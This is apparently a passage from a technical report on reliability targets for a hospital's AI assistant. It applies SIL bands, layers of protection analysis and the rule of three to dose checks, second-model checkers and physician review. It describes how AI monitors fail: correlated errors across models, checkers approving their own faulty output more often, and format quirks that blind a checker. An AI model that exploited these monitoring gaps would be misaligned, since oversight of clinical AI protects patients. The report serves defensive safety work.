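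0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) = 0.045

The measured result was 4 percent. Repair worked at least 80 percent of the time for every type of fact, whereas detection ranged from 19 to 94 percent. Polat and colleagues therefore advise engineers to work on detection. The second half of the formula matters most when a model is already very accurate, because there are few errors to fix and many correct answers that could be changed to wrong ones.

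### Why a daily check counts as high demand

A check with 99.5 percent coverage fails on 0.5 percent of demands. That rate is within the SIL 2 band for failures per demand, but those bands are meant for protection that rarely has to act, known as low-demand mode. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) sets the limit for this mode at one demand a year. Above that rate, a function is in high-demand mode, or in continuous mode if it keeps the process safe as part of normal operation.

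Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that a rarely used shut-off can be broken for months without harming anyone, so the important measure is the chance that it is broken when needed. They contrast this with equipment that needs constant protection. Any failure of that protection may lead directly to a hazardous event, so the important measure is how often it fails.

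| Level | Low demand: chance of failing on a demand | High demand: dangerous failures per hour | The hourly rate as one failure every |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

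If the assistant makes 1,000 dose suggestions a day and 2 percent are harmfully wrong, the check faces about 20 demands a day, or more than 7,000 a year. The low-demand bands clearly don't apply. With 99.5 percent coverage:

20 errors per day × 0.005 = 0.1 misses per day

0.1 / 24 = about 0.004 misses per hour

If every miss is dangerous, this rate is about 400 times the SIL 1 ceiling of 10⁻⁵ an hour. To get below that ceiling, the check could miss only about one error in 83,000, a coverage of 99.9988 percent.

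Using the other measure wouldn't help. Lundteigen and colleagues note that IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, permits either measure in high-demand mode without saying how to choose. But a function that faces more demands must be less likely to fail on each one to keep accidents equally rare. In their example, a function needs SIL 2 with two demands a year and SIL 3 with 20. For the hospital, one miss in 83,000 is in the SIL 4 band for failures per demand, although the equivalent hourly rate is only SIL 1.

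The low-demand calculation also counts the benefit of regular proof tests (61508 Association, *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6*, 2024). Testing a valve often reduces the time it can be stuck before somebody notices. But a dose check with a missing rule will miss the same doses however often the hospital repeats the same test.

Not every miss is dangerous, because a doctor, pharmacist or nurse may still notice the error. But even if they caught 99 of every 100 misses, the hourly rate of dangerous misses would be about four times the SIL 1 ceiling.

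The hospital could also count per patient. If the 1,000 suggestions concern 1,000 different patients, each faces about 4 misses per million hours, which is within the SIL 1 band. This reasonably describes one patient's risk, but an integrity level applies to a safety function, and the hospital has one dose check for all patients. The hospital can keep its target of one harmful dose in 10,000 suggestions as long as it doesn't present that target as SIL 2.

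### Which outputs have a simple check

The check can carry the requirement only if somebody can write a simple program that recognises the harmful outputs. That is possible for some kinds of output but not for others:

| Kind of output | What a simple program can decide | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A value with a safe range | Whether the value is within the range | A wrong value within the range |
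| An action that needs permission | Whether this user or agent may take it | A permitted action that is a mistake |
| A calculation | Whether the result follows from the inputs | A wrong input or the wrong formula |
| Code | Whether it passes the tests | Faults that the tests don't exercise |
| A summary | Whether names, doses and dates match the source | A missing fact or a changed meaning |
| Open advice | Whether it contains certain words | Bad advice in ordinary words |

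Formal proofs have the strongest checks. In *SLED-IFV* (2026), a language model helps prove that computer hardware doesn't leak information. The model suggests ways to split the proof into easier parts, and a separate program, called a solver, accepts the proof only if it can establish every required step. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce an accepted proof. For one hardware design, good suggestions cut the solver's time from 281 seconds to about 7.

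Permissions are also fairly easy to check. Misra and colleagues test advice for operators of chemical plants. They turn each recommendation into a structured record, then check the evidence, the model's authority, the procedure and the simulated physical consequences. A recommendation that fails any of these checks is ineligible. A model can therefore diagnose a fault correctly and still fail because it proposed to operate equipment when its role was only to alert somebody. The framework is for evaluating models, not for protecting a working plant, and its developers say that passing it is not a safety certification.

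Ranges are the easiest property to check, but they are also the easiest to overrate, because a value within the range can still be wrong for a particular patient. A common treatment dose of the blood thinner enoxaparin for an 80 kg adult is 80 mg twice a day, but with severe kidney impairment the usual dose is 80 mg once a day. A rule that allows up to 80 mg twice a day would let a patient with severe kidney impairment receive double the right amount.

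Suppose that 120 of every 200 harmful doses lie outside the permitted range. The range rule then has 60 percent coverage and leaves 8 harmful doses in 1,000. To reach 99.5 percent, the hospital would need another check that caught 79 of the remaining 80.

Summaries and advice are harder to check because that requires understanding the patient's situation. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar difficulty with self-driving cars, where a guard often needs its own AI to perceive the road. A program can still check the easy parts, such as the drugs and allergies in a summary, but the rest depends on the model and the doctor who signs the summary.

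### What existing checkers catch

Several teams have measured how well their checkers work. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease while a smaller model checked each claim against European guidelines. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) includes a model that checks claims about diabetes against a guideline. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) built a checker for reports on damaged medical devices. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) uses a model to check real patients' prescriptions rather than a model's output.

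| Checker | Errors caught | False alarms or other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Masimov and colleagues | 36 to 41% in a single run | About half of all flags were not true hallucinations |
| *DIASENTINEL* | 16 of 20 unsupported claims | None among 20 supported claims |
| Polat and colleagues | 19 to 94%, depending on the type of fact | 107 of 116 flags in one category were on correct answers |
| Sigloch and Benzmüller | 83% of invented values, 72% of invented statements | Final review took twice as long |
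| *A Real-World Evaluation* | All 206 patients with a significant problem | 12 of 71 patients without one |

Only the NHS checker comes close to 99.5 percent. It flagged every patient who needed a change, but identified the problem fully correctly in only 59 percent of them. The study's 206 cases are also too few to establish a 99.5 percent detection rate, because the confidence interval extends down to 98.2 percent. If the hospital's dose check caught 83 percent of errors, as the device checker's rules for structured values did, it would leave 34 harmful doses in 10,000, which is 34 times the target.

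The cardiology study shows why a checker also needs testing. It examined all 606 claims that the checker flagged on its first pass and found that 235 of the flags were the checker's mistakes. Others reflected different sources or versions of the guidelines. The system then rewrote flagged claims, which introduced 35 percent of the genuine errors left in the final answers. The process still helped overall, reducing genuine errors to 1.7 percent. Combining the flags from three runs raised detection to between 71 and 80 percent.

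Coverage can also drop sharply for trivial reasons. In the chemistry study, Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of the molecular formulas wrong, but the checker caught almost none of these errors because the model wrote the numbers as subscripts, which the checker couldn't read. A hospital that changed its model could lose most of its protection in the same way, even if the new model was more accurate. The hospital should therefore make its checker block any dose it can't read.

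Most of the chemistry checker's false alarms about band gaps, an electrical property of materials, came from its reference data. The database held calculated values that were systematically too low, while the models gave correct experimental ones. Accepting either kind of value reduced the apparent error rate from 34.6 percent to zero.

### The cost of rejecting good outputs

Engineers call a false alarm that triggers a safety function a spurious trip. It interrupts production and can also be dangerous. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a railway whose signalling system shuts down unnecessarily. Staff then have to direct the trains by hand, and might let two trains onto the same section of track.

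A checker can look much better in a study than it would in daily use, because false alarms depend on how many outputs are right. In the NHS study, 94.5 percent of the flagged patients really had a problem, but so did 74 percent of all the patients. In the hospital, only 20 of 1,000 daily dose suggestions are harmfully wrong. A checker with the same rates would flag all 20, along with about 166 of the 980 good ones:

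20 / (20 + 166) = 11 percent

Nearly nine in ten flags would be false, and staff might start to dismiss them without looking. At five minutes each, the 186 flags would take more than 15 hours a day to review, compared with 83 hours for every suggestion, so the checker could still be worth having if staff kept taking its flags seriously. For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 17 percent to about 2 percent.

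Designers can usually reduce false alarms by accepting more misses. An early example is SafeLLM, a filter for maintenance advice at offshore wind farms, which Walker, Rothon and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring for Large Language Models*, tested on 2,000 sentences. It converts each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and rejects sentences that are too similar to known unsafe ones. Raising the similarity needed for a rejection gave these results:

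| Similarity threshold | Unsafe sentences caught | Safe sentences wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 86% | 23% |
| 0.65 | 70% | 20% |
| 0.70 | 52% | 9% |
| 0.75 | 31% | 1% |

None of these settings would be good enough for the hospital, partly because similar sentences can have opposite meanings. For example, "Follow safe practices" and "Ignore safe practices" had a similarity of 0.81. The results are weak evidence about today's checkers because ChatGPT wrote the test sentences and decided which were safe, and language models have improved greatly since then.

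The same choice comes up when a checker returns an uncertain result. In the *DIASENTINEL* test, the checker missed four unsupported claims, three of which it had marked "uncertain", which the system treats as a pass. Treating those as failures would have raised detection from 80 to 95 percent, but might have blocked some supported claims. For a routine dose suggestion, the hospital should block uncertain cases, because the doctor can look up the dose in a minute or two. An uncertain result on an urgent antibiotic order should go straight to a pharmacist who can decide immediately.

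## How much credit a second model or a human reviewer deserves

A program can check a dose or a patient's name, but it can't reliably tell whether a summary has changed the meaning of a consultation or whether a reply gives bad advice. To catch these errors, the hospital has to rely on a second language model, a member of staff or both. The protection they give depends on how many errors each one misses and whether they miss the same ones.

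### Layers of protection analysis

Engineers in the process industry use a method called layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how much imperfect safeguards reduce risk together. They take one accident scenario, estimate how often it would begin, and list the safeguards that could stop it. They then give each independent safeguard, or layer, a risk reduction factor, as the industry body EEMUA explains. A layer that fails one time in 10 when needed has a factor of 10. The factors multiply, so the gas vessel's shut-off (100) and relief valve (10) together cut the risk by a factor of 1,000.

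A safeguard has to meet several conditions to earn its factor. GE's *Safeguards and IPLs* applies four of them to an alarm on a high-pressure vessel. If the liquid in the vessel falls too low, pressure can escape and burst weaker equipment downstream. A controller normally prevents this, and the alarm is there in case the controller fails. A doctor who approves draft replies to patients would find the same conditions harder to meet:

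| Condition | The low-level alarm | The doctor who approves replies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | It has its own connections and hardware, separate from the controller's | Only if the doctor judges from the patient's message and record, not from the draft |
| Specific | It measures the liquid level, which is the source of the danger | Doubtful if the task is just to approve the reply |
| Dependable | It is available at least 90 percent of the time | Unknown until somebody measures it |
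| Auditable | Staff can inspect it routinely | A log shows that the doctor clicked "approve", not what they read |

Credit also depends on the scenario. The consultancy Primatech notes that a safeguard may count as a protection layer for one hazard but not another, and that mistakes about this are common. The hospital's pharmacist might deserve credit for catching tenfold doses but none for catching doses based on a fabricated kidney result.

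People usually get credit for reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most. Bridges (2010) explains in *LOPA and Human Reliability* that analysts normally assume a trained operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm one time in 10, if there are at least 20 minutes to act. A specialist study of human reliability may justify a factor of 100 if there is much more time. Bridges says that even the factor of 10 requires more than a written procedure and a training course, because the company also has to test its operators at least once a year and keep the results.

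If one person's mistake could start the accident, Bridges also gives no credit as a protection layer to anyone in the same workgroup or to the supervisor, because people who work together soon come to trust each other. Another group counts only if it shares no staff with the first, has a reason to look for mistakes, and can show through audits that it works independently. A doctor who has used the assistant every day for a year and nearly always found it right may trust it much as colleagues trust each other.

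Companies don't always apply these conditions carefully. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009), written after the Buncefield fuel depot explosion in England, examined in detail how seven companies had analysed the risk of a tank overflowing. Some were inconsistent in how they handled the links between safeguards and the events that set off an accident, and many of the results depended mainly on estimates of human error. At one site, operators watched a level gauge and stopped the delivery if the tank got too full. A separate alarm was there in case they didn't. The alarm had its own wiring, but somebody still had to respond by contacting the ship and shutting the delivery down by hand.

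### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose that two checks each miss 10 percent of harmful errors. If they are independent, they both miss 1 percent:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Engineers often allow for shared causes with a beta factor, which is the share of each check's failures that come from a cause affecting both. With a beta factor of 0.2, a fifth of each check's misses are shared:

shared misses: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

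separate misses that coincide: (0.8 × 0.1)² = 0.0064

total: 0.02 + 0.0064 = 0.0264

The two checks together miss about 2.6 percent of errors, so adding the second one cuts the misses by a factor of about 4, not 10. Further checks with the same weakness add very little:

| Number of checks | Missed if all are independent | Missed with a beta factor of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
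| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

Strict LOPA gives no credit to a layer that isn't fully independent. According to *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis*, this is too pessimistic for a partly dependent layer, while full credit would be too optimistic. The beta factor allows partial credit, but someone has to determine its value.

With valves and sensors, an engineer can look for a shared power supply or a shared pipe. Shared causes are harder to see in software, because two programs with no code in common can still fail on the same difficult case. Knight and Leveson showed this in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Most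 versions rarely failed, but at least two failed together on 1,255 of the cases, far more than independent failures would produce, because the students had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

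Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors. So did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A better model will usually make fewer errors as the checker, but a larger share of them may be errors the first model also makes.

To see what this does to a check, imagine a second model that answers each question itself and raises an alarm if its answer differs from the first model's. It catches an error if it is right, and also if it is wrong in a different way. Suppose that it is wrong on half of the questions that the first model gets wrong. If the two then give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, the check misses:

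0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent of errors

If models chose at random among three wrong options, a check by a second model would miss about 17 percent of errors. It could miss more on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At that rate, the check would miss about 43 percent of errors.

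Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If their individual error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part is the overlap that would happen by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge whether simple claims were true, and found a correlation of about 0.25 between their written answers. For two checks that each miss 10 percent, this gives:

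0.01 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0325

A beta factor of about 0.27 would give that result. That factor may be too low for the hospital, because these models judged fixed statements, and Gorbett and colleagues expect more overlap when one model checks text that another has written.

Using a checker from a different developer, as is commonly advised, helped little in a study by Gorbett and colleagues. The study used probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind, the share rose slightly. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so the hospital would gain much more from testing particular pairs than from choosing a checker by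 its developer.

### Voting and disagreement

If one checker isn't enough, the hospital could ask several and follow the majority. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to checking a line in a summary against a transcript. An answer counted as correct if it matched what most of 100 people had said.

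Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges (k) with an average correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6. People scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure across three sets of questions. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. In the Colombian study, the majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

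Larger panels don't remove the problem of shared errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2 percent). An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models was only about 2.3 percent. Seventeen is a small number, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a failure by every model. Still, the result suggests that estimates based on pairs can understate how often a whole panel fails together.

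Several models may be more useful if the hospital ignores the majority vote and sends an output to a person whenever any model disagrees. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the Colombian questions, so hardly any errors would have passed without a disagreement. In Kohli's main test, the nine models all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on about 29 of those. The drawback is that a person would have to review the other 681. If that person were reliable, about 29 wrong answers would remain, compared with 280 from following the majority. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so a hospital would probably see fewer disagreements.

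Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. For example, a checker could be asked whether the transcript records that the patient has a penicillin allergy, and then whether it records that the patient has none. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them. In their worked example, two models both accept 10 false claims out of 100 and contradict themselves on 6 of these. The other 4 go undetected because both models are wrong without contradicting themselves.

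### Models that favour their own answers

A model is a particularly poor judge of its own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models write programs and then predict whether each program would pass a set of tests. Running the tests showed which predictions were correct, so correctness was not a matter of taste. Most of the models were more likely to approve a faulty program if they had written it themselves, and several were more than 50 percent more likely to do so.

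GPT-5 was the best judge in the group, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct. But it was 20 times as likely to pass its own faulty code as faulty code from unrelated models, probably because a model that could recognise a fault would often have avoided making it. The effect was weaker when the models judged whether a text followed simple instructions, such as "no commas". Most of them still favoured their own texts, but the difference was statistically clear for only two.

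Medical answers show a similar pattern. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 620 questions from practising US doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without knowing which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average and by nearly three places for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naming the models reduced the bias slightly, so hiding the names does not prevent it. The models may be responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning.

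Ansari and colleagues' rankings don't measure how many dangerous answers a judge would approve, and their comparison with doctors' opinions isn't finished. A model may sometimes rank its own answer more accurately than the others do. Pombal and colleagues' tests are better evidence about missed errors. Pombal and colleagues also compared models with a panel of judges on medical conversations, and found more self-preference on criteria about emergency referrals, such as for the hospital's patient with chest pain, than on criteria about accuracy.

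The hospital should therefore measure its checker's detection coverage on errors from the model that writes its drafts. If a checker misses 20 percent of errors by unrelated models and is 50 percent more likely to miss its own, its coverage falls from 80 to 70 percent when it also writes the drafts. This can happen unintentionally, for example when a supplier replaces the drafting model with the one that already does the checking. In Pombal and colleagues' study, using five judges from different families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

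### What doctors miss in AI drafts

Most hospitals would answer these worries by saying that a doctor reads every reply before it goes out. Biro and colleagues tested that safeguard in 2025. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and could edit the drafts before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

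On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors: a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. Fifteen of the 20 doctors let through the reply about ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days.

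Missing two thirds of errors gives a risk reduction factor of:

1 / 0.666 = 1.5

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) would credit a human reviewer with a risk reduction factor of up to 10. *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, a 2024 paper from Mass General Brigham, found that 7 percent of AI-drafted replies would be unsafe if nobody edited them. At that rate, a reviewer with a factor of 10 would leave 7 unsafe replies in every 1,000, and one with a factor of 1.5 would leave about 47. Current models probably write fewer unsafe drafts, but that doesn't raise the reviewer's factor.

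A more reliable model could even make the reviewer worse. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, and complacency tends to increase as automation becomes more reliable. More than one draft in five was wrong in their test, and a doctor who meets one bad draft in 200 has much less reason to stay alert. But the test was a simulation with 20 doctors from one region and only four errors. Doctors answering their own patients know more about them and have more at stake, so they might catch more. The miss rate of two thirds shouldn't be treated as a constant, but it is far higher than one in ten.

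The doctors didn't notice a problem. Afterwards, 90 percent said that the drafts were trustworthy and 75 percent that they were safe to use. A hospital that surveyed its staff would have been reassured that review was working.

Counting edits would be misleading too. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 doctors, but no more than 9 sent the draft unedited, so in each case at least 4 doctors must have changed the wording and left the error in. Yet researchers usually count edits. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. It reports that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit the drafts, and that common measures were the amount of editing and the length of messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations from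 a real patient portal, but it focuses on the time doctors spend on corrections. These studies can show whether drafts save work, but not how many harmful errors the doctors overlooked.

### When people do catch errors

People can be very dependable in other conditions. Bridges describes surprise drills at two chemical plants, one in Texas and one in Malaysia. A supervisor or engineer handed an operator a card describing a critical alarm and timed the response. The operators passed all 78 drills, taking between 2 and 7 minutes on average when they had 10 or 15 minutes available. Even allowing for luck, 78 successes in a row suggest a failure rate below about 4 percent.

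But the card told the operators that something was wrong. Bridges points out that the drills didn't test whether they would have noticed the alarm. They only had to know what to do, which they had practised. A doctor reading a draft reply gets no alarm. LOPA's factor of 10 is for responding to alarms, so it is too generous a starting point for a reviewer who has to find errors unaided.

Doctors also find errors when checking is their main task and they have something to compare the text with, as Asgari and colleagues' reviewers did with their transcripts. Taylor and colleagues gave 31 doctors a form that asked separately about accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations and bias, so the doctors knew what to look for. Neither study had a list of known errors, so we don't know how many the doctors missed. The method is also slow. During Taylor and colleagues' pilot, the doctors created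 7,545 notes with the scribe and completed the form for 356, less than 5 percent.

So "a doctor reviews it" can describe quite different safeguards. A quick approval of a fluent draft may deserve almost no credit, while checking the draft against the transcript might deserve a lot, once someone has measured how well that works.

### How far a reviewer can lower the level

The hospital rated consultation summaries and orders as C2, or normally controllable, because it assumed that a pharmacist, a nurse or another doctor would usually stop the harm. Carmakers typically use C2 when at least 90 percent of drivers could avoid the accident, and C1 when at least 99 percent could. If the hospital uses the same threshold for C2, its staff have to catch at least 90 percent of these errors to justify the rating.

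Three people who each caught only a third of the errors wouldn't be enough, even if their mistakes were completely independent:

0.666 × 0.666 × 0.666 = about 0.30

The doctor, pharmacist and nurse would together miss 30 percent of errors, so the controllability rating would have to be C3. That would raise summaries from ASIL B to C and orders from ASIL C to D. For the three to catch 90 percent together, each would have to catch about 54 percent, or more if they tended to overlook the same errors. They probably would, because a nurse who sees that a doctor and a pharmacist have approved an order has good reason to trust it.

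The same rule applies to schemes that lower a model's risk rating when a person supervises it. Otten and colleagues' proposal to have a legal expert verify the legal tool's answers is sensible, but it should lower the tool's risk rating only as far as the expert's measured rate of catching errors justifies. Until that rate is measured, the cautious choice is to keep the rating where it would be without the reviewer. The hospital can still ask for the review, but it can't use the review as a reason to do less checking elsewhere.

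For draft replies, the approving doctor's review counts as a check, not as part of controllability. The residual error calculation should therefore use a coverage of about one third for that review, unless the hospital has better figures of its own.

### What would earn more credit

The most useful change is probably to give the reviewer information that the model didn't produce. A doctor could read the patient's message and record its urgency before seeing the draft. This takes a few seconds, and a program could then flag any draft that treated an urgent message as routine. The reviewer would respond to a specific alarm, as the plant operators did, instead of searching for a problem that might not be there.

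The same applies to automatic checkers. Yin describes a mathematical verifier that passed all 42 of its own tests but failed in use because the language model it was checking had given it the wrong subproblems to verify. In the hospital, a second model that reads the recording of a consultation is a much better check than one that reads only the summary, although it may misunderstand the recording the same way the first did.

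The hospital can also plant errors. If it adds 20 drafts with known mistakes to every 1,000 real ones, it can measure what each reviewer catches, and reviewers will see mistakes often enough to keep looking for them. The software must stop every planted draft from reaching a patient. The planted mistakes must also resemble real ones, because a reviewer who spots misspelt drug names may still miss a child with ketoacidosis. This much practice isn't unusual in other industries, and Bridges cites a nuclear power plant where each operator spent about 60 hours a year demonstrating responses to critical alarms.

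Bridges estimates that fatigue can increase human error rates by up to 20 times and a badly managed workload by up to 10 times. Suppose clinicians have a combined ten hours a day to review 600 draft replies, or one minute each. If a program could identify 500 that need no medical judgement, such as those about opening hours, the clinicians would have six minutes for each of the other 100.

When the program cuts the number of drafts clinicians read, it will sometimes set aside one that needed a doctor. Suppose that 6 of the 600 drafts are harmful and the program wrongly sets aside one of them. Clinicians who catch a third of errors would have found 2 of the 6 by reading everything. For the change to be worthwhile, they now have to find more than 2 of the remaining 5, or over 40 percent. That seems achievable with six times as long for each draft and one harmful draft in 20 instead of one in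 100, but the hospital would need to plant errors to find out.

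## Showing by testing that the target has been met

The hospital's target is at most one harmfully wrong dose suggestion in 10,000 after all the checks. Planting errors shows how many mistakes each check catches, but that alone doesn't show that the target is met. The most direct test is to sample the suggestions that passed the checks, judge each one and count the harmful errors. The sample has to be large to show that the hospital meets the target, even if it contains no harmful errors.

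### The rule of three

Suppose that a share p of the suggestions is harmfully wrong. If errors are independent, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5 percent, the hospital can reject that value of p with 95 percent confidence. The highest value it can't reject is where:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = about −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives:

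p = about 3/n

After n outputs without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. To lower that bound to one in 10,000, the hospital needs 30,000 suggestions without a harmful error. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same figure, and 46,000 for 99 percent confidence.

The hospital can allow for a few failures if it plans a larger sample:

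| Harmful errors found | Outputs needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

It has to choose a row in advance, because extending the test after each error would give a bad system several chances to pass.

A system that only just meets the target of one error in 10,000 outputs will usually fail this test, which requires 30,000 outputs without an error. A system with a true error rate of one in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of passing. At one in 100,000, the chance is 74 percent.

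The assistant makes 30,000 dose suggestions in a month, but at five minutes each, judging them would take a pharmacist 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. Testing the model and its check separately is much cheaper. Suppose the hospital judges 3,000 suggestions before they reach the check and finds 60 harmful errors, or 2 percent. The upper bound on the model's error rate is then about 2.5 percent. If the check also catches all of 750 planted errors, its miss rate is at most 3/750, or 0.4 percent:

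0.025 × 0.004 = 1/10,000

This takes 3,750 test cases instead of 30,000. The confidence is somewhat lower because either bound could be wrong. The result also depends on the planted errors being as hard to catch as real ones. If the check caught every planted error but only 90 percent of real ones, 20 suggestions in 10,000 would be harmful.

### Why testing can't show very low rates

Aircraft engineers have had this problem for decades. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a flight computer whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Such a computer would run for an average of 10 billion hours before it failed. Testing several copies at once helps, but not enough:

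| Copies on test | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fixing faults during the test and extrapolating the improvement would still take too long. Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to estimate how long it would take to find the last fault that had to be fixed before each program was reliable enough. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

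Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. They show that an observer who knows only that a system has run for some time without failing should give it only an even chance of running for as long again. After 30,000 suggestions without a harmful error, this observer would expect a 50% chance of at least one in the next 30,000, which is a month's output.

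Butler and Finelli describe an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in testing. If the flight computer handled one input a day instead of ten a second, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall from over a million years to about 16 months. The dose assistant is closer to this case, since a supplier could generate a month of suggestions in a few hours. But Butler and Finelli add that someone also has to check whether each answer is correct, which can take much longer than producing it.

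Computing has become far cheaper since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that very extensive testing is now feasible. They say other doubts therefore matter more, such as whether engineers can trust the test oracle, the means of telling right answers from wrong ones. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, saying that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. The hospital may be able to show by testing that it meets a target of one in 10,000 for doses, because a program can do much of the judging. This is much harder for replies to patients, because a doctor would have to read every one.

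### Using evidence from before the test

The hospital may have good reasons to trust its dose check before testing begins. For example, the check might be a short program that several reviewers have read and that other hospitals have used for years. Unlike the rule of three, a Bayesian calculation can include such evidence.

People can be overconfident about their own systems. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which reduces this risk by requiring only a limited statement of belief. Many prior beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

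Suppose that the reviewers are 80 percent confident that the rate of harmful errors is at most one in 100,000. In the worst case that fits this statement, there is an 80 percent chance that the rate is exactly one in 100,000 and a 20 percent chance that it is just above the limit of one in 10,000. After n suggestions without a harmful error, the confidence that the system meets its target is:

0.8 × e^(−n/100,000) / [0.8 × e^(−n/100,000) + 0.2 × e^(−n/10,000)]

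This reaches 95 percent after about 17,300 suggestions. The saving depends heavily on the initial confidence:

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Outputs needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

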